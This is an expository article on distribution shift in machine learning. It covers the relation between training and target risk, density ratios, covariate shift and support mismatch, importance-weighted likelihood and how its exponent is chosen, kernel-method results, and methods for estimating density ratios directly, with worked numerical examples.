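# Why a model fit to a training distribution can miss a different target distribution

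## Training risk, target risk and the four ways they come apart

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable parameters. Training tunes the parameters until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, in the hope that the fit carries over to new cases. Most of the theory behind that hope assumes that the examples and the new cases come from the same source, but often they don't. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis risk score that hundreds of American hospitals use and that did substantially worse in practice than its vendor had claimed. The paper's running example is a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It is right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

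Researchers call a mismatch between the training and target distributions distribution shift, or dataset shift. Large language models are as exposed to it as hospital software, because their developers train them on whatever problems and solutions they can collect and then evaluate them on something else.

### Risk under one distribution, and under two

Some vocabulary first. Each case is a pair: an input $x$, such as a photograph or a maths problem, and an output $y$ that counts as right for it. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the output of a model $f$ falls from $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A distribution $P$ gives every pair a probability, and the risk of $f$ under $P$ is its expected loss:

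$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0/1 loss, risk is just the error rate.

We can't compute a risk exactly because we have only a finite sample from $P$. Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes the standard workaround, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training sample from those the learning machine can represent. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM. According to the paper, ERM approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample grows when the average losses converge uniformly to the risks, meaning that the largest gap between the two, over every function in the set, shrinks to zero. For yes/no classification, Vapnik gives a bound on that gap that depends on the sample size and the VC dimension of the function set (the largest number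 of points that its functions can label in every possible way). The bound holds for any $P$.

The bound holds for any $P$, but the training sample and the future cases must come from the same $P$. Now suppose there are two distributions. The training distribution, $P_0$, generates the training data. The target distribution, $P^*$, is the one on which the makers want the model to do well. Risk under $P_0$ is training risk, and risk under $P^*$ is target risk. Given enough data, ERM finds a model with low training risk, but no step of the procedure uses $P^*$.

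So low training risk guarantees nothing about risk under $P^*$ without an assumption that relates the two distributions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the photographs stay the same but all the labels are swapped, so that every cat now counts as a dog, a classifier with 1% error before the swap has 99% error after it. The photographs alone don't reveal the change. Nobody expects this swap, but ruling it out still requires an assumption about the world for which the training data contain no evidence.

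### The density ratio

There is one exact relation between the two risks. Write the target risk as a sum over all possible pairs, then multiply and divide each term by $P_0(x,y)$:

$$\sum_{x,y} P^*(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P_0(x,y)\,\frac{P^*(x,y)}{P_0(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\,[\,w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

For continuous quantities, integrals and densities replace the sums and probabilities. The quantity $w(x,y) = P^*(x,y)/P_0(x,y)$ is the density ratio: how much more probable a case is under the target than under training. When it multiplies a loss, people call it an importance weight. If a pair is four times as common in the target, its loss counts four times. Target risk is therefore an average over training data after all, only a weighted one. (Finding $w$ when nobody knows either distribution is a problem with a literature of its own.)

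*Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba technical report on a model for scientific and mathematical reasoning, starts from this identity and derives two sources of high target risk, a large ratio and a high loss. Each case contributes the product of the two, so a kind of problem that is forty times as common in the target as in training does no harm if the model gets it right.

The ratio splits in two, because any joint distribution factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$:

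$$w(x,y) = \frac{P^*(x)}{P_0(x)} \times \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

The input factor compares how often an input comes up in the two distributions, and the output factor compares how probable a given output is for that input. If the two distributions give the same output probabilities for every input, the output factor is 1 and the weight depends on $x$ alone. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) relies on this simplification to estimate target risk from training samples. In the example with swapped cats and dogs, the input factor is 1 everywhere, so the mismatch comes entirely from the output factor.

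The identity divides by $P_0$, so $P_0$ must be positive wherever $P^*$ is. The region where a distribution is positive is its support. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that weighted training risk equals target risk for every classifier if the training support covers the target support. If some of the target support lies outside the training support and the loss is always positive, weighted training risk is lower than target risk for every classifier. This is because the weighted average runs only over training cases, so a pair that never occurs in training adds nothing to it, however badly the model would do there. The textbook chapter describes the weight of an unseen case as infinite, which is fair as a warning, although no infinite weight enters the calculation.

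### Language models as policies

Much of the recent work on these questions concerns language models and uses its own terms. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it writes a response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the prefix, which is the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions in states. The prefix is the state and the next token is the action.

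Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of general text, then post-train it for the work they want it to do. Two post-training methods matter most here, and *Select and Improve* (2026) defines both. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies prompts with responses, and training raises the log-probability of those responses. This is ERM with the negative log-probability as the loss. If the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02.

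In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), someone supplies prompts and a program that checks answers. The model samples its own responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) use a problem from a 2025 mathematics competition about counting the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a certain equation. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 117, and 0 otherwise. Their version of the training objective also includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

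SFT responses are usually off-policy data, meaning they come from a source other than the model being trained, while RLVR uses on-policy data, sampled from that model. $P_0$ is therefore a fixed distribution of prompts and responses in SFT, but in RLVR only the prompts stay fixed, and the responses change as the model learns. During SFT, the model also predicts from prefixes of responses written by other people or models, whereas in use it has to continue its own. Zhao and colleagues point out that such training may not correct errors that arise only on prefixes the model generated itself.

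$P_0$ and $P^*$ normally differ in post-training. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes the typical setup as abundant data from a general training distribution and a little from the target, such as when SFT uses a broad mixture of tasks but the goal is to do well on one particular benchmark.

### Four mechanisms

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues list four ways in which a model fitted to $P_0$ can miss $P^*$. They wrote the list with language models in mind, but none of the definitions requires the model to be a language model.

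Covariate shift means that the inputs differ in frequency, $P_0(x) \neq P^*(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Inputs that are common in the target may be rare in training, and the model's losses on them then contribute little to the average training loss. Xu and colleagues mention only the difference in inputs. The usual definition also requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, because otherwise the input factor alone would be the wrong weight.

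Support mismatch means that some region $A$ has $P^*(A) > 0$ and $P_0(A) = 0$, so the target includes cases that never occur in training. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. The training data contained no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear. The textbook describes this as extreme covariate shift that conventional methods probably could not correct. A missing region removes the guarantee, but a classifier may still do well on the target. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on two squares of a two-by-two grid and tested them on all four. The reweighted classifier did well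 in one version of the task and failed completely in another.

Underweighted hard cases are high-loss cases that appear in training, but too rarely for the model to learn them in limited training. Each training step makes a small parameter update based on a few examples. Xu and colleagues argue that a large share of these updates comes from easy examples, while the errors are concentrated in a small region that benchmarks often overrepresent.

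Conditional output shift means that $P_0(y \mid x) \neq P^*(y \mid x)$, so the same input calls for a different output. One example from the textbook is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a correct translation in one state is odd in another. For language models, Xu and colleagues list differences in solution style, the structure of the written reasoning and answer format. After they tried reinforcement learning on problems whose answers were all numbers, their model was markedly worse at replying with an option letter when a multiple-choice question asked for one.

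### One model, three kinds of problem

An invented example shows how the mechanisms interact and where the list is uneven. Suppose a model solves three kinds of mathematics problems. After training, its error rate on each kind is the same whichever distribution the problem comes from.

| Problem type | Share of training | Share of target | Error rate | Weight | Points of training error | Points of target error |
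|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 2% | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Competition | 10% | 40% | 40% | 4 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Proof | 0% | 20% | 90% | undefined | 0 | 18.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 5.8 | 34.8 |

The same model has an error rate of 5.8% on the training distribution and 34.8% on the target. To estimate the target error from training problems alone, we can reweight them to match their shares of the target. Easy problems get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and competition problems a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4, which gives a weighted error of 0.8 + 16.0 = 16.8%. This estimate includes the two kinds of problem that training covers but misses the 18 points from proofs. Fang and colleagues proved that this shortfall must occur.

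The weights average 0.8 over the training data instead of 1, a sign that the training data is missing part of the target. The missing fifth is the proofs' share of the target. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common practice, removes this sign. The estimate is then 21%, which is the right error rate for the covered part of the target but still far too low for the whole.

Support mismatch is better understood as the limit of covariate shift, as the density ratio grows without bound, than as a separate problem. Suppose proofs make up a small share $\varepsilon$ of training, replacing some of the easy problems. Each proof then has weight $0.2/\varepsilon$, which is 20 if one training problem in a hundred is a proof and 2,000 if one in ten thousand is. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the identity holds and proofs contribute the correct $\varepsilon \times (0.2/\varepsilon) \times 90 = 18$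 points. At $\varepsilon = 0$ they contribute nothing. A finite sample can lose this contribution even when $\varepsilon$ is positive. If one problem in ten thousand is a proof, a sample of a thousand problems contains no proof about 90% of the time, and the weighted error computed from such a sample is 18 points too low. Theoretical work has tended to avoid this regime. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

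The word "never" is even less precise for a language model's outputs. A policy gives positive probability to a vast number of token sequences that it will not produce in practice, so Zhao and colleagues consider exact support too broad to be useful. They count a prefix and its next token as supported only if the model reaches them more often than a threshold whose value is a matter of judgement.

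Unlike the other three, underweighting has more to do with limited training than with any difference between distributions. Competition problems are a tenth of the training data but account for 4.0 of the 5.8 points in the training error column, so fully minimising training risk, with a flexible enough model and no time limit, would mean fixing them. The neglect of hard cases comes from the training procedure, not from ERM as a principle. If each update uses a batch of eight problems drawn at random, the chance that a batch contains no competition problem is $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the average batch contains 0.8 of one. If training stops early, the model learns the easy problems but not the competition problems. The same would happen if the target had the same 90/10 mix as training and every density ratio were exactly 1. The shift in frequencies increases the error contributed by competition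 problems from 4 points to 16.

The table leaves out conditional output shift because it treats every correct solution as graded correct. Suppose a grading program reads each answer only from a box at the end of the response, much as Xu and colleagues grade their own model. The model gets 65.2% of target problems right. If it writes a quarter of its correct answers somewhere else, such as in the last sentence, its scored accuracy drops to three quarters of 65.2%, or 48.9%, even though it solves the same number of problems.

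Reweighting problem types won't change that, because the habit is the same for all three, but it does show up in the output factor of $w$. Suppose three quarters of the training responses put the answer in a box and all target responses do. Boxed responses then have an output factor of 1/0.75, about 1.33, and the others have a factor of 0. If no training response used a box, the factor for boxed responses would be undefined, and the output shift would also be a support mismatch, over input-output pairs rather than inputs.

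The border between those two mechanisms is also unclear from the other direction. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that where an input has zero probability in training, the training version of $P(y \mid x)$ can be given any value, so an average of output differences over the target can also come out as anything. In the example, the training distribution contains no proofs, so it defines no right way to write one up that could be compared with the target's. The factorisation of $w$ is therefore well defined only where the two supports overlap.

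Cai and colleagues take this into account when they split a real drop in performance into three parts. They compare outputs only on a shared distribution of inputs that are reasonably common in both training and target data. The three parts cover hard but familiar inputs that have become more frequent, a changed relation between inputs and outputs, and inputs that are rare or absent in training. Each part suggests a different remedy. For the employment model, the remedies are to reweight the West Virginia data, look for additional features or collect new labels in Maryland, and survey the groups that West Virginia lacks.

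With the paper's preferred formula for the shared distribution, the 29-point gap in the example splits into 4.7 points for familiar hard inputs, 0 for changed outputs and 24.3 for rare or unseen inputs. With another formula that is also acceptable by the paper's own account, the split is 3.8, 0 and 25.2. The paper acknowledges that the allocation between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The method takes the finished model as given, so it has no term for undertraining. It therefore can't distinguish a competition problem that the model gets wrong because it had too little training from one that no amount of training would have fixed.

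## Covariate shift and the importance-weighted loss, from 2000

Cai and colleagues use density ratios to explain a drop in a finished model's performance. Statisticians had long used the same ratios as weights during fitting, which produces a different model. Covariate shift suits this use because the weight is then just the input factor, $w(x) = P^*(x)/P_0(x)$.

Reweighting was used outside machine learning by about 1950. Physicists simulating particles passing through thick shielding found that hardly any got through, so they sampled from altered probabilities that sent more through, then multiplied each result by the ratio of the true probability to the altered one. This method is called importance sampling. In survey statistics, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a similar estimator in 1952. It divides each respondent's answer by that person's probability of being in the sample,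 so someone with a 1 in 100 chance of inclusion represents 100 people.

In 1979 the economist James Heckman studied self-selected samples, such as wage data, which exist only for people with jobs. If the decision to work depends on unrecorded traits that also affect pay, workers and non-workers with identical records would earn different wages. This is a conditional output shift, which weighting by $x$ can't correct. Heckman instead added a correction term to the regression. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, say that such selection may include a form of covariate shift, which it does when selection depends only on the recorded inputs.

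### The weighted log-likelihood

The standard treatment of covariate shift is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). (The *LSIC Home Page* offers a program for the least-squares version dated December 1997.) Shimodaira starts from a parametric model $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, a family of conditional distributions with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ that gives the training outputs the highest probability. The weighted version is

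$$\hat\theta_w = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, a form of ERM. If the weights are density ratios, the average of the weighted terms converges to the expected log-likelihood under the target as the sample grows. Under standard regularity conditions, the estimate is then consistent for the target in the sense that it converges to the parameters with the lowest target risk in the family, whereas the ordinary estimate converges to those with the lowest training risk.

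Kanamori and Shimodaira restate the argument in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. They point out that if the model is misspecified, weights other than the density ratio generally lead to parameters with a higher target risk, so the density ratio is the best choice given enough data. They treat the two input densities as known or already estimated, which is a large assumption in practice.

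### Fitting a line to a curve

A small example shows the effect of misspecification. The true relation is $y = x^2$, without noise, and the model is $y = ax$, a line through the origin. The only inputs are $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the training distribution and 0.1 and 0.9 in the target distribution.

Least squares, which is maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise, minimises the expected value of $(x^2 - ax)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = \mathbb{E}[x^3]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. Under the training distribution,

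$$a = \frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 8}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4} = \frac{1.7}{1.3} \approx 1.31$$

This line is fairly close at $x = 1$, where it predicts 1.31 instead of 1. At $x = 2$ it predicts 2.62 instead of 4. The squared errors are 0.095 and 1.917, so the target error is $0.1 \times 0.095 + 0.9 \times 1.917 \approx 1.73$.

The density ratios are $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ at $x = 1$ and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ at $x = 2$. Multiplying each training term by its weight gives

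$$a = \frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 \times 8}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 \times 4} = \frac{7.3}{3.7} \approx 1.97$$

The new line predicts 3.95 at $x = 2$, and the target error falls to 0.10. But it predicts 1.97 at $x = 1$, where the right answer is 1, and the training error rises from 0.28 to 0.85. No line through the origin fits both points, so changing the weights can only improve the fit at one point by worsening it at the other.

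Adding an $x^2$ term makes the model $y = ax + bx^2$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the error is zero at both inputs, so this choice minimises the average error under any positive weights. The weighted and unweighted fits are therefore both exact.

A model can fit both points without using the true formula. A line with an intercept, $y = 3x - 2$, also passes through both, so weights would not change its fit either. It is wrong only at other inputs, such as $x = 3$, where it predicts 7 instead of 9. Whether a model is misspecified thus depends on the inputs it will be used on, and the training data may not include some of those.

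### Why a correct model needs no weights

The same reasoning works with noisy outputs. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, course slides on covariate shift, give a short proof. Suppose some parameter value $\theta^*$ gives exactly the true conditional distribution. For any single input $x$ and any other value $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\log p(y \mid x, \theta^*)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\log p(y \mid x, \theta)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \theta^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)\big) \geq 0$$

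The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. So $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss at every input, and therefore also minimises the average over any distribution of inputs. The parameters that minimise training risk also minimise target risk.

If the training inputs determine the parameters, covariate shift therefore harms the population fit (the one we would get from unlimited data) only when the model is misspecified. They would not determine them if every training input in the example were 1. Any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 would then fit perfectly, and most of those pairs would be wrong at $x = 2$.

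The target risk can still differ from the training risk. If outputs at $x = 2$ are noisier than at $x = 1$, even the true model has a higher risk on a target that favours $x = 2$. Reweighting can't lower that risk, because the true model is already the best available.

When the model is misspecified, an unweighted fit can be badly wrong for the target distribution. In Kanamori and Shimodaira's example, the truth is $y = -x + x^3$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.3, and the model is a straight line with an intercept. Training inputs are Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The best line has a slope of 0.5 for training and −0.73 for the target, so the unweighted fit has a slope of the wrong sign. A line can fit the target well because the cubic is nearly straight over most of the target's range. With 100 training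 points, the weighted line was close to one fitted by ordinary least squares to 100 new points from the target.

### The exponent between 0 and 1

Weighting by density ratios does not always give the best target fit in the family, because it can increase the variance of the estimate. A few training cases with large weights can dominate the sum, and the other cases then do little to average out their noise. When the model is correct, weighted and unweighted estimates converge to the same parameters and differ only in variance. Shimodaira showed that uniform weights are asymptotically optimal in this case.

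For moderate samples and imperfect models, Shimodaira proposed a compromise: raise the density ratio to a power.

$$w(x) = \left(\frac{P^*(x)}{P_0(x)}\right)^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the unweighted fit, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fully weighted one. A smaller exponent moves the weights closer to 1, which reduces the variance but leaves some bias towards the training distribution.

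The line through the origin shows the trade-off once the outputs are noisy. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the weights are $1/3$ and 3, and without noise the fit is $a = 1.8$, with a target error of 0.21. The table gives the expected squared distance between the model's prediction and $x^2$ under the target when Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5 is added to every training output and exactly nine tenths of the training inputs are at $x = 1$.

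| Training examples | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.29 | 7.81 | 11.05 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

With 20 examples, only two are at $x = 2$, and the fully weighted fit depends almost entirely on them, so ignoring the shift is better. With 1,000 examples, the noise has mostly averaged out, and the unweighted fit's error is almost all bias. At sample sizes in between, half-strength weights give the best fit.

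Computing such a table requires knowing the truth, so the exponent has to be chosen using the data. Shimodaira derived an information criterion for this, which extends the Akaike criterion. It is the sum of the loss on the training data, always weighted by the full density ratio regardless of which weights produced the fit, and a penalty for how much the fit depends on the particular sample. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 in the cubic example, the loss falls and the penalty grows, and their sum is lowest at $\lambda = 0.56$.

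The selected exponent also rises as the model becomes more misspecified. Kanamori and Shimodaira ran 1,000 simulations of an experiment in which the analyst chooses where to collect most of the training data. They fitted a quadratic to data from a true function with a cubic term whose size they varied. When the cubic term was small, the criterion selected exponents near 0 and did better than full weights. As the term grew, the exponents approached 1, and full weights did slightly better than the criterion.

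Sugiyama and colleagues instead used cross-validation, which measures error on held-out training data. Ordinary cross-validation is misleading here because the held-out cases also come from the training distribution. To correct for this, they multiplied each held-out loss by its density ratio. They proved that, when one case is held out at a time, this gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on one fewer case. The proof holds for any loss, model and training method, but it assumes the ratios are known.

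In one regression test, a straight line was fitted to 150 points from a curve. The training inputs were centred on $x = 1$ and the target inputs on $x = 2$. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation selected the exponent on the importance weights, and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation selected it. Choosing each exponent by the test error itself, which is impossible in practice, gave 0.069.

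### Maximum likelihood with a finite sample

Shimodaira's optimality result for correct models had two limits: it compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, and it held only as the sample grew without bound. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both. They assume that the model family contains the true $P(y \mid x)$ and that the learner has $n$ labelled training examples and no target labels. They then bound the excess target risk, the amount by which the estimate's target risk exceeds that of the true parameters. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, it is at most

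$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I^* I_0^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

$d$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. The matrices $I_0$ and $I^*$ are the Fisher information under the training and target distributions. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected loss curves around the true parameters. A small $I_0$ means that the training data give imprecise estimates of the parameters, and a large $I^*$ means that target predictions are sensitive to errors in those estimates. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) combines the two.

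The bound requires the first and second derivatives of the average loss to concentrate around their expected values, the third derivatives to be bounded, and the training loss to have a single local minimum. The sample size must also exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. The density ratio may be unbounded, which matters because even moving the mean of a Gaussian makes it so.

Ge and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, under similar conditions that include invertible information matrices and a convex excess risk. The bound is the same trace divided by $n$, up to a constant factor. So no method can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case over nearby parameter values.

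In the example, the correct one-parameter model is $y = bx^2$ with Gaussian noise. Its information is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$, which is 2.5 in training and 14.5 in the target, so the trace is $14.5/2.5 = 5.8$. Without the shift it would be 1. The shift therefore makes the expected excess error about six times as large for the same number of examples, even though the population fit is exact.

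Weights would make it worse. For the weighted estimate, Ge and colleagues replace the trace with a quantity that contains the squared weights, which is 8.9 in the example. They prove that this quantity is never smaller than the unweighted trace when the model is correct.

In their linear regression case, training inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in each of $d$ dimensions, while target inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The trace is $\|\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 d$. In 100 dimensions with $\sigma = 1$, moving the mean by a distance of 10 only doubles the trace, from 100 to 200. But for very large shifts, the threshold on the sample size grows like $d^3$, which is a million for $d = 100$ before constants and logarithms.

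For misspecified models, the recommendation reverses. Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters in cases where the weighted version converges to the right ones. Their bound for the weighted estimate, however, requires a bounded density ratio. Their matching lower bound covers only specially constructed distributions and model classes, so it shows that weighting can be optimal under misspecification but not that it generally is.

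### Kernel methods

Parametric models are restrictive, and a flexible enough model might make the weights unnecessary. Kernel methods are a good way to test this mathematically. The kernel determines a space of functions, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and the method chooses a function from that space while penalizing complicated ones.

Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the kernel's function space contains the true function and that the kernel and its eigenfunctions are bounded. They also assume that the loss is convex and that, near the true function, its expected value rises at least quadratically with the distance from that function. Squared, logistic and hinge losses can all meet these conditions.

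If the density ratio never exceeds some constant $\alpha$, the unweighted estimate reaches the best possible rate for squared loss, up to logarithmic factors. This is because no input is more than $\alpha$ times as common in the target distribution as in training, so the estimate's expected squared distance from the truth under the target is at most $\alpha$ times that under training.

Feng and colleagues also consider density ratios that may be unbounded but whose square has a finite average over the training data. The unweighted estimate still converges to the truth, but their bound on its squared error is much weaker. For a kernel with a finite number of dimensions, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data. Weighting the loss by density ratios cut off at a threshold that grows like $\sqrt{n}$ gives a bound that shrinks like $1/n$, again ignoring logarithms.

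They conclude that the unweighted estimate is suboptimal here, but a slow upper bound can't prove that by itself. Regression with a finite-dimensional kernel is linear regression on a fixed set of features, and Ge and colleagues' theorem gives unweighted linear regression a $1/n$ rate when the model is correct and their conditions hold. Stronger evidence comes from earlier work by Ma and colleagues (2023), who, according to Ge and colleagues, proved that ERM is suboptimal for covariate shift in kernel spaces. Ge and colleagues' bounds also depend on the particular pair of distributions, while the kernel bounds cover the worst pair that satisfies a limit on the ratio.

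In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, which uses squared loss, when the function space does not contain the true function. They assume bounded outputs, limits on the moments of the weights, and a unique best approximation to the true function within the space. Unweighted regression then converges to the best approximation for the training distribution, while regression weighted by density ratios converges to the best approximation for the target distribution. The line through the origin, with its slopes of 1.31 and 1.97, is an example of the same effect in a much smaller space.

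How often the problem arises depends on the kernel. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any square-integrable function as closely as we like, so its best approximation, if it exists, is the true function. Linear kernels, polynomial kernels and kernels built from a fixed number of random features can't do this, so for them the weights can still matter even with unlimited data.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correctly specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity moves a model closer to correct specification, which would explain why large models often cope well with covariate shift. But extra capacity doesn't guarantee that a model can match the true function exactly, because even a very large space of smooth functions contains no function with jumps.

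## Estimating density ratios and the variance they add, from 2004

The worked examples so far used known weights. In practice we usually have training inputs, unlabelled target inputs, and no formula for either distribution.

Sometimes the way the data were collected supplies the weights. In 2004 Bianca Zadrozny analysed training sets that each member of a population enters with a probability depending only on $x$, a result that Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, restate. Write $s=1$ for a case that gets in. If the target is the whole population, Bayes' rule gives $P_0(x) = P^*(x)\,P(s=1 \mid x)/P(s=1)$, so

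$$w(x) = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

If the training set includes one in ten cases overall but only one in fifty of a particular kind, each training case of that kind has a weight of 0.1/0.02 = 5. When researchers don't know the selection probabilities, they have to estimate the weights from the inputs.

### Why dividing two densities works badly

The most direct way to estimate a density ratio is to estimate both densities and divide. A kernel density estimator estimates each density by putting a small bump on every data point and averaging the bumps, but it works poorly in high dimensions because hardly any points are close together. If data are spread evenly over a unit cube, a box with sides of 0.1 holds a tenth of them in one dimension and one ten-billionth in ten dimensions. The bumps must then be either so narrow that they leave most of the space uncovered or so wide that they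 blur the density.

Dividing by the estimated training density makes the errors worse. If the true density at some input is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, the weight is twice what it should be. Such errors are most likely where training inputs are scarce, which is also where the weights tend to be largest.

The ratio can be much simpler than either density. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues ran a test in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007) in which both distributions were Gaussian with unit variance in every dimension, and the target mean was shifted by 1 along the first axis. The ratio is $\exp(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})$ however many dimensions there are, because the other coordinates cancel. With 100 training and 1,000 target inputs, estimating each density separately and dividing gave an error that rose sharply as the number of dimensions went from 1 to 20. Methods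 that estimated the ratio directly did better when their settings were well chosen.

### Four direct estimators

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues published in 2006, looks for weights that make the training inputs resemble the target inputs on average. Matching the ordinary mean is not enough, since many different weightings have the same mean. The method therefore represents each input by a function $K(x,\cdot)$ that gives its similarity to every possible point, and matches the averages of these functions:

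$$\min_{\hat w}\ \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\hat w(x)\,K(x,\cdot)] - \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[K(x,\cdot)]\,\Big\|^2$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to matching all the moments. But the method returns weights only at the training points, so it is hard to choose the kernel width by testing on held-out data.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed, produces a function instead. It treats $\hat w(x)P_0(x)$ as an estimate of the target density and minimises the divergence of the true target density from it. That divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\log w] - \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\log \hat w]$, and only the second term depends on the estimate. The problem becomes

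$$\max_{\hat w}\ \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\log \hat w(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\hat w(x)] = 1,\ \ \hat w \geq 0$$

Neither density appears on its own, so sample averages can replace both expectations. KLIEP builds $\hat w$ from Gaussian kernels centred on target inputs and chooses their width by evaluating the objective on held-out target inputs. Target inputs are often plentiful because they need no labels.

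Least-squares importance fitting, introduced by Kanamori and colleagues in 2009, minimises the squared error of the ratio itself. The unknown $w$ drops out here too, because $w(x)P_0(x) = P^*(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(\hat w - w)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\hat w^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\hat w] + \text{constant}$$

If $\hat w$ is a sum of bumps whose heights can be positive or negative, the best heights solve a system of linear equations, so this method is fast.

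The fourth approach uses an ordinary classifier. Pool $n_0$ training inputs with $n^*$ target inputs, label each by its origin, and train the classifier to predict the label. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that an input in the pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

$$c(x) = \frac{n^* P^*(x)}{n^* P^*(x) + n_0 P_0(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{n_0}{n^*} \times \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

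The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples, and the second is the classifier's odds. In the two-input example, $x=2$ has probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the target. With 1,000 training cases and 100 target cases, the pool contains 100 training cases and 90 target cases at $x=2$. The odds are $90/100 = 0.9$, and multiplying by $1000/100 = 10$ gives the correct weight of 9. At $x=1$ there are 900 training cases and 10 target cases, so the weight is $10 \times 10/900 = 1/9$.

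Leaving out the correction multiplies every weight by the same constant. This doesn't change the minimiser of a plain weighted loss, but it makes the estimate of the target risk wrong and changes the relative strength of any added penalty.

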